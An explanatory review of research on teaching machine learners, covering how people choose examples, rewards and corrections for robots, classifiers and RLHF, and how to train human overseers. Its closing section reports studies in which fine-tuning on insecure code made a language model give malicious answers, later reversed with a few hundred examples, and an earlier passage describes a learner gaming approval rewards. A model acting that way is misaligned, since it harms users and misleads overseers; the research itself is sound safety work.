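In their model, an object has d features with values between 0 and 1, and the correct rule is a threshold of 0.5 on the first one. The learner picks at random from all the single-feature thresholds that fit the examples. Suppose the teacher shows a positive example with value a on the first feature and a negative one with value b. The first feature then contributes a − b to the version space, and the other features together contribute an amount c. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so c is about (d − 1)/3. The learner's expected error is:

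R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

It is lowest when a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1)/2 and b = 1 − a.

With a single feature, c is 0 and both examples belong at the boundary, as in the classical theory. With two features, the best values are 0.77 and 0.23, and with ten they are 0.94 and 0.06. Two examples right at the boundary leave almost no room for a threshold on the correct feature, so the learner nearly always picks a wrong feature and is right only half the time. Extreme examples help only a little at first. With ten features, the most extreme pair lowers the expected error from 50% to 44%.

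Further examples soon contradict most of the wrong features. With ten features, and half the examples positive, c falls from 3 after two examples to an average of 0.6 after four and 0.13 after six. With these values, the formula puts the best positive example at 0.94, then 0.82, then 0.70. The teacher should therefore approach the boundary gradually, as the people who began with extremes roughly did.

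The explanation covers only this group. Khan and colleagues leave the equally common end-to-end strategy for later work, along with the prediction that people would start at the boundary if the objects had only one feature. The model also assumes that the teacher has no control over the irrelevant features. This is reasonable for photographs, but someone who can rewrite an example can keep those features the same. Then c is 0, and the boundary is again the best place to start.

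### Evidence that people choose helpfully

Other experiments give a more favourable picture of human teachers. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, propose a model called pedagogical sampling. It assumes that a teacher who wants to convey a rule h chooses the examples d with probability:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe in h after seeing d. The exponent α measures how consistently the teacher picks the most convincing examples. At α = 0 the teacher chooses at random among examples that fit the rule, and at large α the teacher almost always picks the most convincing ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout.

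Suppose a rule marks one or more neighbouring cells in a row of three. There are six such rules, all equally likely at first. The teacher wants to convey the rule that marks all three cells, but can only show two of them. If the teacher shows the first two, the learner can't tell whether the third is marked, so it gives the right rule a probability of 1/2. The same is true if the teacher shows the last two. If the teacher shows the two outer cells, only the right rule fits, because the marked cells have to be neighbours. A teacher who chooses each pair in proportion to the probability it would give the right rule shows the outer cells with probability 1/(1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1/2, compared with 1/3 for a random choice.

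A learner that accounts for this can infer more. If it sees that the first two cells are marked, it now gives the two-cell rule a probability of 4/7, because a teacher with all three cells in mind would often have shown the outer ones. A teacher who anticipates this inference shows the outer cells slightly more often, about 54% of the time. The full model repeats this reasoning until the probabilities stop changing.

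*Showing versus Doing* (2016) gives the example of teaching "even numbers". A teacher could show 2, 2 and 2 or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct, but a learner who saw only the first would probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2".

Shafto and colleagues tested the model by showing 18 students 30 rectangles on a screen. For each one, the students clicked on two points to help a learner guess where the rectangle was, and the computer marked each point as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corner regions, where random clicking would have put 50%. Of the outside points, 97% were in the nearest of three bands around the rectangle, against 33% for random clicking.

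In a second experiment, 28 students chose three lines from a set of 27 to teach someone how the lengths varied. Nearly half chose one of the six shortest, one of the six longest and one in between. A random draw would produce such a set 18% of the time.

People also reasoned as the model describes when they were the learners. When Shafto and colleagues told them that a teacher had picked two points inside a rectangle, they drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but people who had picked the points themselves without seeing the rectangle did not.

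### Helpful examples and the fewest examples

These results don't show that people teach with as few examples as possible. In the trials that Shafto and colleagues analysed, every teacher had to give exactly two points or three lines, so the experiments only tested which examples people chose. The model also doesn't penalise giving more examples. With α = 1, it predicts that a teacher with three cells to convey fails to choose the best pair about half the time, so people's choices can fit the model well and still be far from optimal.

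Two opposite corners are enough to identify a rectangle only if the learner assumes that the teacher has marked the corners. For their calculations, Shafto and colleagues used a 6 × 6 grid with 196 possible rectangles. Suppose the target covers columns 3 to 5 and rows 3 to 5. Marking two opposite corners leaves 25 possible rectangles, while marking the centre cell and the one to its right leaves 70. After seeing the corners, a learner that may choose any rectangle that fits still needs four more examples, one just outside each side.

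The number of examples people can give also affects which ones they choose. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026) asked 24 adults to teach the appearance of invented alien species by showing one, two or three members. The members of each species varied gradually between two extremes. With one example, participants most often chose the midpoint (26.4% of trials), followed by the two extremes (12.5% each). With two, they most often chose both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the midpoint. Participants could show only members of the species, so the study didn't test whether they would have used non-members to mark its boundary.

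When people teach a rule with several conditions and can decide when to stop, they seldom use the most efficient examples. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, 22 of 24 unguided teachers sensibly began with a positive example, but only two gave a positive example that changed every irrelevant feature at once.

### Clusters of similar examples

*Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017) studied more realistic rules and let people choose which examples to give and how many. Its 39 participants taught regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text. Most had never used one, so the instructions described the four rules in plain English. One rule required a string to consist of at least three a's and nothing else. The other three required exactly five digits, an "s" at the end, or square brackets at the start and end. Participants wrote their own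 strings and marked each as matching the rule or not.

Participants gave one to 13 examples per rule and mislabelled 6.6% of them. Many counterexamples were near misses, made by slightly changing a string that matched. For the bracket rule, one participant gave "[dog]" as a match and "dog" as a non-match, then did the same with "cat" and "123". If strings that differ by only a couple of characters count as one cluster, each set had 3.27 clusters on average, compared with about five expected by chance. The first string in a cluster was a match in 102 cases and a non-match in 28.

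An optimal teacher also changes one thing in a positive example to show that a condition of a conjunction matters. Ouyang and Frank's participants probably found this easier than Khan and colleagues' did, because Ouyang and Frank let them write new examples. Ouyang and Frank suggest that people may teach differently when they can only select existing cases, such as X-ray scans. Their participants still weren't efficient, since "cat" and "123" mostly repeated what "dog" had shown. Others gave too few examples, such as a single "aaa", which fits many other rules.

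Ouyang and Frank showed each set to ten other people, who often guessed the rule from a handful of examples. Some made guesses that the teachers had not ruled out, for instance that the five digits had to be in increasing order or that any repeated letter would fit the rule.

### Watching the learner respond

Teachers might choose better examples if they could see how each one changed the learner's predictions. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching*, first posted in 2020, Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues tested this with 800 people, without explaining to them how the learner worked. Each person taught the learner the coloured regions of 12 maps, using eight clicks per map. After every click, the screen showed the learner's new boundaries and accuracy.

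One learner was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the colour of the closest click. The other was a decision tree, which divides the map using if-then rules. For each learner, 200 people could see where they had already clicked and 200 could not. Eight clicks could reproduce every map perfectly, because the researchers had generated each map from eight points.

People generally did better than random clicking with both learners. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, they were no better than random on the first map but improved with practice. They were reliably better from the second map onwards if they could see their earlier clicks, and from the seventh if they couldn't. With the decision tree, they beat random clicking from the start, but their lead did not reliably grow.

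People can therefore learn to teach from immediate feedback, but how well this works depends on the machine learner. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the clicks help more with a nearest-neighbour classifier because it stores nothing else, whereas they affect a decision tree's rules less directly. They tested only two simple learners, so it is unclear how far this applies to neural networks, where one example rarely has such a visible effect.

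### Rewards and punishments as messages

People also don't always use praise and punishment the way a reinforcement learner interprets them. The learner treats feedback as a reward to maximise, but a person may mean "that was the right move" and expect the learner to understand. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to distinguish feedback used as reinforcement from feedback used as communication.

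Ho and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants a dog to follow a garden path into the house and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. A dog that understands the biscuits as approval soon learns the route, but one that only wants biscuits can keep pacing back and forth on the path. If the owner doesn't punish steps back, the dog gets ten biscuits for pacing 20 steps and only three for walking three steps into the house. They call this a positive reward cycle. The owner can remove it by punishing steps back enough to cancel the reward, or by rewarding the dog only when it reaches the house.

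If people meant their feedback as an incentive, they should avoid such cycles or remove them once the learner starts pacing. In three sets of experiments, participants judged single actions by virtual dogs, trained a dog programmed to improve over time, and taught algorithms that treated feedback as either an incentive or a message. In all three, they showed a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as messages. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier version of this work, found the same in two experiments. Mott and Solomon (2025) similarly found that people think different kinds of punishment send different messages, some of which change behaviour more effectively than others.

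A system that maximises its users' approval can therefore learn the wrong behaviour even when each of their judgements is correct. Ho and colleagues' alternative learner infers the target behaviour that best explains all the feedback so far, so it can learn the path from the biscuits without starting to pace back and forth.

### Should a learner assume that its teacher is helpful?

If people choose examples to be informative, a learner that assumes so can learn from fewer examples. Ouyang and Frank tested this by giving two learners the example strings that their participants had written. One learner assumed that the strings were a random selection, and the other that a helpful teacher had chosen them. Each had to pick the right rule from three candidates. In the most favourable setting, the helpful-teacher assumption raised the probability of the right rule from 0.25 to 0.8, and it generally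 did no worse in the others. The test was a favourable one, however, because there were only two wrong rules to exclude and Ouyang and Frank built their model of the teacher from example sets that people had written for the same rules.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examine what happens when a robot makes the wrong assumption about how a person is acting. A literal person just does the task well, while a pedagogic person acts so as to show the robot what they want. The paper calls a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

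Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is known to be allowed, and the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is too. If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on it half the time, while a pedagogic person always does, to show that it is allowed. After seeing someone take the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that the grass is allowed to 1/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to 0, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. If the person was actually literal, the grass may be allowed even though the pedagogic robot has ruled it out.

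Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds for any task in which person and robot share the same goal. If U is how well the pair does, then:

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, and so does at least as well with it as a literal person would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. A robot that mistakes a pedagogic person for a literal one therefore does at least as well as a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

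They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people, collected for *Showing versus Doing*. Participants moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some participants were paid only for their own score. The others were also given a reason to teach, a bonus based on how well another person did after watching them. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. But even with the people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

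Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't all teach as the pedagogic model predicts. It described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of teachers, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

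A more accurate model of people didn't help either. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring the goals behind it. In their example, only one of three behaviours is ambiguous between two goals. It occurs three times in the data, once with the first goal and twice with the second. One model treats it as equally likely under both goals, so the joint probability of the three correct goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Another treats it as twice as likely under the second goal, which raises the joint probability to 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148. But the first model predicts the behaviours better overall, because it is more accurate about the unambiguous ones.

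These studies suggest a test for when a designer should assume that a person is teaching. If p is the probability that the person is teaching, the assumption is worthwhile when p times the gain from being right exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from being wrong. Ouyang and Frank found a large gain, but Milli and Dragan found none, even among people who had been asked to teach. If there is no gain, no value of p justifies the assumption. The literal interpretation is safer until the designer has tested the assumption on the people who will give the corrections.

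*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a more cautious way for a robot to interpret corrections, which people give by pushing its arm. The robot learns less from a push that would be a poor way of achieving any of the goals it can represent, because the person probably had something else in mind. In a user study, the robot learned fewer things that people had not meant to teach it when it used this method.

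### Differences between teachers

A single model of "the human teacher" also leaves out how much people differ. In Milli and Dragan's data, estimates of how pedagogic each person was tended to fall into two groups, so the average described few people well.

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) examined whether such differences affect what the learner achieves. Fifty untrained adults first took six short tests of abilities such as reaction time, spatial reasoning and predicting movement. They then watched an agent play three computer games (bowling, finding treasure in a maze and hide-and-seek) and rated its behaviour continuously for ten minutes per game by moving a mouse. The agents trained by the 15 highest scorers did better than the average for all 50 people. The strongest indicators of agent performance were two spatial tests, one on mentally rotating shapes and the other on judging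 which pieces fit together.

The study did not establish what the better trainers did differently. Some of the difference may come from the system, which assumes the same reaction delay for everyone (two seconds in bowling and one second in the other games). If someone takes longer, the agent links their rating to the wrong moment. This explanation fits the finding that reaction time was related to success in hide-and-seek, the fastest-changing game. Measuring each person's delay and adjusting for it would show how much of the difference is due to timing and how much to judgement.

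## Training and guiding people to give more informative corrections

A few lines of instructions can make people much better at choosing examples for a machine learner. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) call such instructions teaching guidance, and tested them in four online experiments in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. The instructions depend on how the learner learns but not on the rule being taught, so a designer can write them once for each type of learner.

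### Step-by-step instructions

In the first experiment, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. Each face had 8 or 16 features with two possible values, and a face belonged to the type if two, four or eight specified features all had the right values. An angry face, for example, had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, whatever its other features. The interface highlighted the features that mattered and labelled every face automatically, so participants only had to choose which faces to show. They could also test the robot on a face, and it answered "Not sure" unless all the rules that still fitted the examples gave the same label.

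Half of the participants received no advice, although they knew that whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples would earn a bonus. The other half received step-by-step instructions based on the procedure for the expense form. They were to show one angry face, show it again with every irrelevant feature switched, and then switch the relevant ones one at a time, restoring each before switching the next.

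| | No guidance | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers whose examples identified the rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Teachers who used an optimal set of examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Robot's average accuracy after the minimum number of examples | 0.39 | 0.82 |

Guidance also shortened the sessions. When explaining their strategy, 18 of the unguided teachers described at least two of the steps. Others tested the robot repeatedly and gave an example whenever it was unsure, which worked but took a long time.

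Even with the steps in front of them, 39 of the 80 guided teachers failed to identify the rule. Since 57 of the 80 reported no problems, some of those who failed didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. The 14 who had trouble following the steps all said the difficulty was with the faces that were not angry. They found it hard to restore the original face and to remember which features they had already switched.

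If a teacher changes one field and forgets to restore it before changing the next, the second example can be uninformative. On the expense form, the two approved claims leave four possible rules, and a rejected claim with no receipt leaves two. Suppose the teacher then changes the limit field but forgets to put the receipt back. Both remaining rules already reject any claim without a receipt, so the new claim eliminates neither. If eight fields matter and the teacher never resets any of them, only the first of the eight rejected claims is informative, and 128 rules remain. Teachers also have more to keep track of when there are more features, and guided teachers came closer to the optimum with 8 features than with 16.

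Cakmak and Thomaz propose two remedies. The interface could store earlier examples and let the teacher build the next one from any of them. Alternatively, the teacher could give only the two positive examples, which people found easy, and let the learner ask about the single-feature changes, as in *Mixed Initiative Active Learning*.

### Borderline examples

For most learners there is no known optimal procedure that a person could follow. Cakmak and Thomaz's alternative is the borderline heuristic, which builds on earlier work by MacGregor. It ranks each example by its distance to the nearest example with the opposite label and shows the closest ones first:

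h(x) = min d(x, x′) over all examples x′ with the other label

Suppose the owner of the mail filter has harmless messages scoring 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29, and spam scoring 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. The values of h are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01 for the harmless messages and 0.01, 0.31 and 0.61 for the spam. The heuristic picks the messages at 0.29 and 0.30, where h is smallest. People can do this without the formula by looking for harmless messages that the filter might mistake for spam, and for spam that looks almost harmless.

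In the second experiment, 40 people used a version of this advice to teach robots face types with 16 features. They had to make their positive examples as different from one another as possible and their negative examples almost positive. This describes every example in an optimal set, but not how many to give. The robots learned more than they did from unguided teachers, but less than they did from teachers who had the step-by-step instructions. When eight features mattered, teachers with this advice took slightly longer than unguided ones, and some complained that they couldn't tell when they had finished.

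The third experiment used a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate 25 pictures of polar bears from 25 pictures of other animals by their colours. Of the 40 participants, those who received the borderline advice chose more varied polar bears and more animals in snow. After five examples their classifiers were more accurate, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). By the end of the session this advantage had disappeared and both groups' classifiers were almost perfect, but guidance still saved some time and examples. With only 50 pictures, unguided teachers could make up for poor choices by showing more pictures.

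In the fourth experiment, 40 people taught a system to recognise the Greek letter alpha by drawing examples and non-examples with a mouse. This time, the guided group's systems were still significantly more accurate at the end, and the group's sessions were shorter on average. Near misses are probably more valuable when people can't show the system every possibility.

The heuristic can mislead people because they judge closeness by features that the learner may not have. Guided teachers often chose a picture of a panda, which resembles a polar bear to a person but was not a borderline case for a classifier that used only colours. Borderline examples are also not always the best ones. Two pictures would have been enough to classify all 50 animals correctly, but they were not the two closest to the border. For a support vector machine, two messages can be too close to the cut-off to be useful.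 A designer should therefore try the heuristic on the actual learner before giving it to people.

### Training people to choose where to correct

Guidance is more useful if people keep teaching well after it ends. In Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, 32 novices taught a simulated pendulum two skills: swinging without slowing down, and moving quickly to a target without overshooting. For each skill they picked two states, each a combination of angle and speed, and the system supplied the correct motor force with a little noise. Participants in the guided group saw a score for their choice and could revise it as often as they liked:

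score = 100 · |det Φ|

Each column of the matrix Φ holds the features of one of the two states. If both columns have length 1, the score equals 100 times the sine of the angle between them. Two states whose features are 10° apart score 17, and two whose features are at right angles score 100. Similar states score low because they test nearly the same combination of the pendulum's parameters, so a little noise in the answers can cause large errors in what the machine learns.

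Because the score doesn't depend on the target, it also works for skills whose correct parameters nobody has written down. This makes it more practical than feedback that compares each answer with a known solution.

Guided participants improved their score by 39 points on average while they could see it, whereas the control group's fell by 4. When the guided participants taught the same skill again without seeing the score, only 3 points of the improvement remained. Yet on the second skill, for which they had received no guidance, they scored 35 points higher than before, and the control group scored 1 point lower. It is hard to explain why training would help people teach a new skill but not the one they had practised. Each person gave only one pair of states per test, so chance may have played a large part. During guidance, the pendulum's own error also fell more in the guided group, but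 the difference was not significant (p = 0.062).

Another approach is to show people what the learner can already do. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured teaching efficiency as the share of the task that the robot had mastered, divided by the number of demonstrations. A teacher whose robot succeeds from 80% of starting points after eight demonstrations has an efficiency of 10%.

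In their first experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm through a maze to teach it to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone. The median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback. It rose to 13.4% when, after each demonstration, participants saw a map of the robot's planned paths from 140 starting points, with successes in green and failures in red. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised it to 14%, not a significant further gain. People who can see where the learner fails may not need much advice on where to correct it.

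Such a map is impractical when each test takes a long time. In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a robot to remove plants from a tray of 100, and each attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds. One group saw no attempts while teaching, a second saw the robot repeat the removal they had just demonstrated, and a third could choose which plants to test. The fourth group saw the robot try the same five plants after every demonstration, one in each corner of the tray and one in the centre.

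Teachers given the fixed tests averaged 23.5% efficiency, compared with 12.8% to 15.3% in the other groups. Those who chose their own tests didn't clearly do better than those who had none, so teachers may need as much help with testing as with demonstrating. Sena and Howard report improvements of about 180% and 169% in the two experiments, but those figures are the new efficiency as a percentage of the old. The actual increases were about 76% and 68%.

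Efficiency also doesn't count the time that people spend watching. Five tests take about two minutes, and sessions were limited to 15 minutes. If that limit included the tests, people in the fixed-test group had time for at most seven demonstrations, and part of their advantage might come from not having time for unnecessary ones.

### Training people to correct more accurately

Choosing the right place to correct doesn't help if the correction itself is poor. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports two experiments on training people to give better corrections, one with a simulated robot arm and one with a physical arm, each with 32 novices. The software picked the states, and participants drew an arrow for the force or movement that the robot should apply. The guided group then saw a second arrow showing the correct answer. After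 eight rounds of practice, everyone taught the same skill again without guidance, then a skill they had not practised. The table shows how much the guided group's teaching error, the distance between the robot's learned parameters and the target, had fallen since the start.

| | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Last practice round, with guidance | 69% | 88% |
| Same skill, without guidance | 51% | about 76% |
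| New skill, without guidance | 50% | 77% |

Zhu and colleagues report an overall improvement of 78.83%, but this is the average of the two results in the first row, which were measured while participants could still see the correct answers. Their average for the new skill is 63.69%. Because the software chose the states, participants learned to give more accurate corrections but did not learn to choose where to give them.

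The control groups practised just as much and saw the robot perform what it had learned after each phase, but their teaching hardly improved. Most of them started with large movements towards the target, then experimented with the direction but failed to adjust the size. They could see from the robot's performance that something was wrong, but they didn't have the second arrow, which showed the guided group what to change.

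The best evidence that training lasts comes from Sun, Zhu and Howard's *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026). They first examined which demonstrations a particular robot could learn from. In simulation, every scripted demonstration succeeded at grasping an object or inserting a peg. When the demonstrations used a consistent path, grip angle and timing, the trained robot succeeded in 75% of attempts on average. When any one of these varied, the average fell to 5%. A person who checks only that each demonstration works could therefore give 30 successful demonstrations and still end up with a robot that rarely succeeds.

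Ten novices then practised with an augmented-reality headset that displayed a corridor for the movement, the correct grip and a speed limit, while ten others practised without these cues. Both groups practised 90 demonstrations on one object, a prism. The results below come from robots trained on 30 new demonstrations per task (30 per route in the obstacle task), which participants gave without any cues.

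| Task | Robot's success, trained teachers | Robot's success, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, after training | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects into a bowl, after training | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

A third group of ten practised with general warnings about speed, collisions and unreachable positions, and kept them during the tests. Their robots succeeded in 20% of attempts with the prism and 27% with the cube. The trained group did far better without any help on screen, probably because their training targeted what this robot needed. The two kinds of feedback differed in content as well as timing, so the comparison doesn't show that training beforehand is better than help during the task.

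Consistent demonstrations can still follow Cakmak and Thomaz's advice to vary positive examples, because the situation can vary while the method stays the same. The simulated demonstrations started from random positions, so they covered a range of situations using one method. A robot that copies movements can't easily learn from several conflicting methods. In the obstacle task, where participants deliberately demonstrated both a left and a right route, the robots continued to use both.

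These results don't show that trained people can manage with fewer demonstrations, because the number was fixed. A 2023 experiment by Sakr and colleagues addressed that question more directly. According to the summary in *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), augmented-reality guidance based on information entropy reduced the number of demonstrations without making the teaching less effective.

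### Training people who judge outputs

Overseers of AI systems more often grade or compare outputs than demonstrate the right behaviour. In the robot study closest to grading, a 2025 experiment by Sun and colleagues, 20 novices used a slider to reward eight preset movements of a robot arm. The ideal reward for reaching a point was −0.01 times the sum of the arm's squared distance from the target and the squared length of its movement, with both distance and length measured in millimetres.

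This formula often contradicts intuition, and people who treat a reward as a message of approval would get it wrong. If the arm is 70 mm from the target and goes straight there in one movement, the ideal reward is −98. If it stays still, the reward is −49. The learner adds up rewards over time, so an arm that stays still loses another 49 points at every step, while an arm that has reached the target loses nothing more.

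Half of the participants saw the ideal reward during practice, which introduced distance, direction and movement size one at a time. Afterwards, the rewards they gave for the practised skill were 83% closer to the ideal, and the robot's error was 89% lower. On a new skill, reaching a line, their rewards were 64% closer. The robot's error was 70% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), although the paper's summary presents it as an improvement. Sun and colleagues suggest that the robot's error is a less sensitive measure in this task because several different behaviours earn the same total reward.

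Learning from comparisons also requires a correct model of what people mean by "better". Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a learner infers a reward function from people's choices between clips of behaviour and then tries to maximise it. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward (its partial return). Another assumption is that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones.

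Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal ten moves away. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects a coin, for a partial return of −2. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a partial return of −3. Clip A has the higher partial return, but even with perfect driving from then on, the vehicle would finish with 35 points instead of 40. Clip A's regret is therefore 5, while clip B's is 0. A person who picks B because it shows better driving is sensible, but a learner that assumes people choose by partial return would learn that coins are bad.

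Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate either regret or partial return, then recorded which clip they chose from each of 50 pairs, with ten people per group. Both kinds of training made people's choices fit the intended model significantly better than the control group's did. Training for regret also led to better reward functions, but training for partial return led to worse ones, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial returns.

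When people applied their training to a different game, only the partial-return group's choices fitted the intended model better than the control group's. People with regret training reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the calculation and then a new game had tired them out. Regret training also had less room to improve people's choices, because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well. Both kinds of training still improved the learned reward functions.

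Changing the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted people's choices slightly but significantly towards the partial return model. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how well choices fitted the regret model. In a game with random events, a question designed to make people consider expected outcomes shifted their choices significantly towards the regret model instead, so designers need to test a new wording before relying on it.

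These results may not apply to most feedback on language models, because people usually judge one complete answer at a time, which largely removes the differences between the preference models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer sequences of decisions.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether training annotators makes each of their judgements more informative for a language model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains why this is hard to measure. There is often no true label, because annotators can legitimately prefer different answers. The finished model's performance is also a delayed and noisy measure of any one person's work, since developers train on many people's judgements together. A direct test would collect the same number of judgements from trained and untrained annotators, then train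 a separate model on each group's data. The robot studies did essentially this, but it costs far more with large language models.

### Could training distort what people want to say?

Training people to suit an algorithm might make their choices reflect the algorithm's assumptions instead of their own views. Someone who cares about good driving but has learned to count points will choose clip A, and the learner will get no information about how they judge the driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods change only how people translate their underlying reward function into choices, not the function itself. If the learner is designed to account for people counting points, it can interpret the choice of A correctly.

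Their experiments can't fully support this reply, because participants had to learn the game's point values before making any choices, so they all had the same goal from the start. An overseer judging whether an answer is tactful has no such values to learn, and might come to care about whatever the training emphasises.

Untrained judgements are also open to outside influence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they knew a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. The wording of a question can also shift people's choices, so there may be no neutral way to ask.

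How serious the objection is depends on what the training covers. Aoyama and Howard's score only affects which states people pick, so it doesn't push them toward particular answers. The practice in the 2025 reward experiment, however, taught people to reproduce the designers' formula, including its penalty for large movements, whether or not they would have chosen that penalty themselves. This is fine if the designers know what they want and only need people to apply it, but it defeats the purpose if the system should learn the overseers' own judgement.

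### A procedure for training overseers

The procedure below combines the best-supported methods. Most of the evidence comes from small studies of robots and simple classifiers, so the procedure is only a starting point for training people to oversee language models.

1. **Find out what helps the learner.** Train it on several sets of acceptable corrections and compare the results. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 simulation, sets of equally successful demonstrations produced success rates from 0% to 87.5%.
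2. **Write instructions for that learner.** If an optimal procedure exists, give it as steps with a clear end. Otherwise, ask for varied positive examples and near misses. Cakmak and Thomaz found that both helped, but the steps helped more.
3. **Let the software keep track.** It should store earlier examples and restore them on request, or ask for the small variations itself. Guided teachers in the face experiment mostly had trouble with resetting and remembering features.
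4. **Practise on cases with known answers, and show the right answer after each attempt.** Zhu and colleagues' participants improved with this feedback, while practice alone did little. Keep the method simple, since Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants appeared to tire when they had to calculate regret.
5. **Show what the learner can do on a fixed set of varied tests.** The nursery workers taught more efficiently with such tests than with tests they chose themselves.
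6. **Remove the guidance and test people on a new task, then again some weeks later.** Judge them by what the learner learns from their corrections. In the 2025 reward experiment, grades on a new skill became more accurate without a reliable improvement in the robot, and Aoyama and Howard's participants lost most of their gain on the practised skill as soon as the score disappeared.
7. **Have some untrained people judge the same cases.** Where their answers differ systematically from those of trained overseers, ask both groups for their reasons before using the data. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues only discovered that one of their questions had moved people towards the wrong model because they had a control group.

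## Correcting language models: how many judgements and which ones

Before anyone corrects it, a language model learns from a large part of the internet's text to imitate careful experts, sarcastic reviewers, fictional villains and many others. This is called pretraining. Corrections then mostly have to teach it which of these to act like. In teaching theory, pretraining corresponds to giving the learner a strong order of preference among rules, and a learner with a suitable order needs few examples.

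Suppose 16 styles of answering are equally plausible after pretraining, and each comparison rules out half of those that remain. Four comparisons then identify the right style. If the right style had a one-in-a-million probability after pretraining, it would take about 20. Real corrections are noisier, and training changes a model only a little at a time, so in practice it takes many more comparisons. But the number needed still depends more on how plausible the right behaviour already is than on how many weights the network has.

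The best-known early evidence is LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer pairs. They argued that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the style and format of its answers. Later work supports this for some kinds of behaviour, but other kinds have taken many thousands of corrections.

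### Reversing misalignment with a few hundred examples

The strongest support comes from OpenAI. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the misaligned model on secure code, four examples at a time, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to 44 test questions. After 35 steps, or 140 examples, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. When they used correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, the figure was 0.5%.

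The published counts of examples are somewhat inconsistent. The paper gives 120 examples for the 35 steps, but at four examples per step the total would be 140. Elsewhere it mentions 200 examples and "a few hundred". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives 30 steps, which makes 120 examples, and reports 0% misalignment. Even 200 examples is only about 3% of the number that caused the misalignment.

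Wang and colleagues explain this using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features that people can often interpret. One feature that became more active after the bad training is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on insecure code had apparently strengthened a character the model had already learned in pretraining, so a few good examples were enough to weaken it again.

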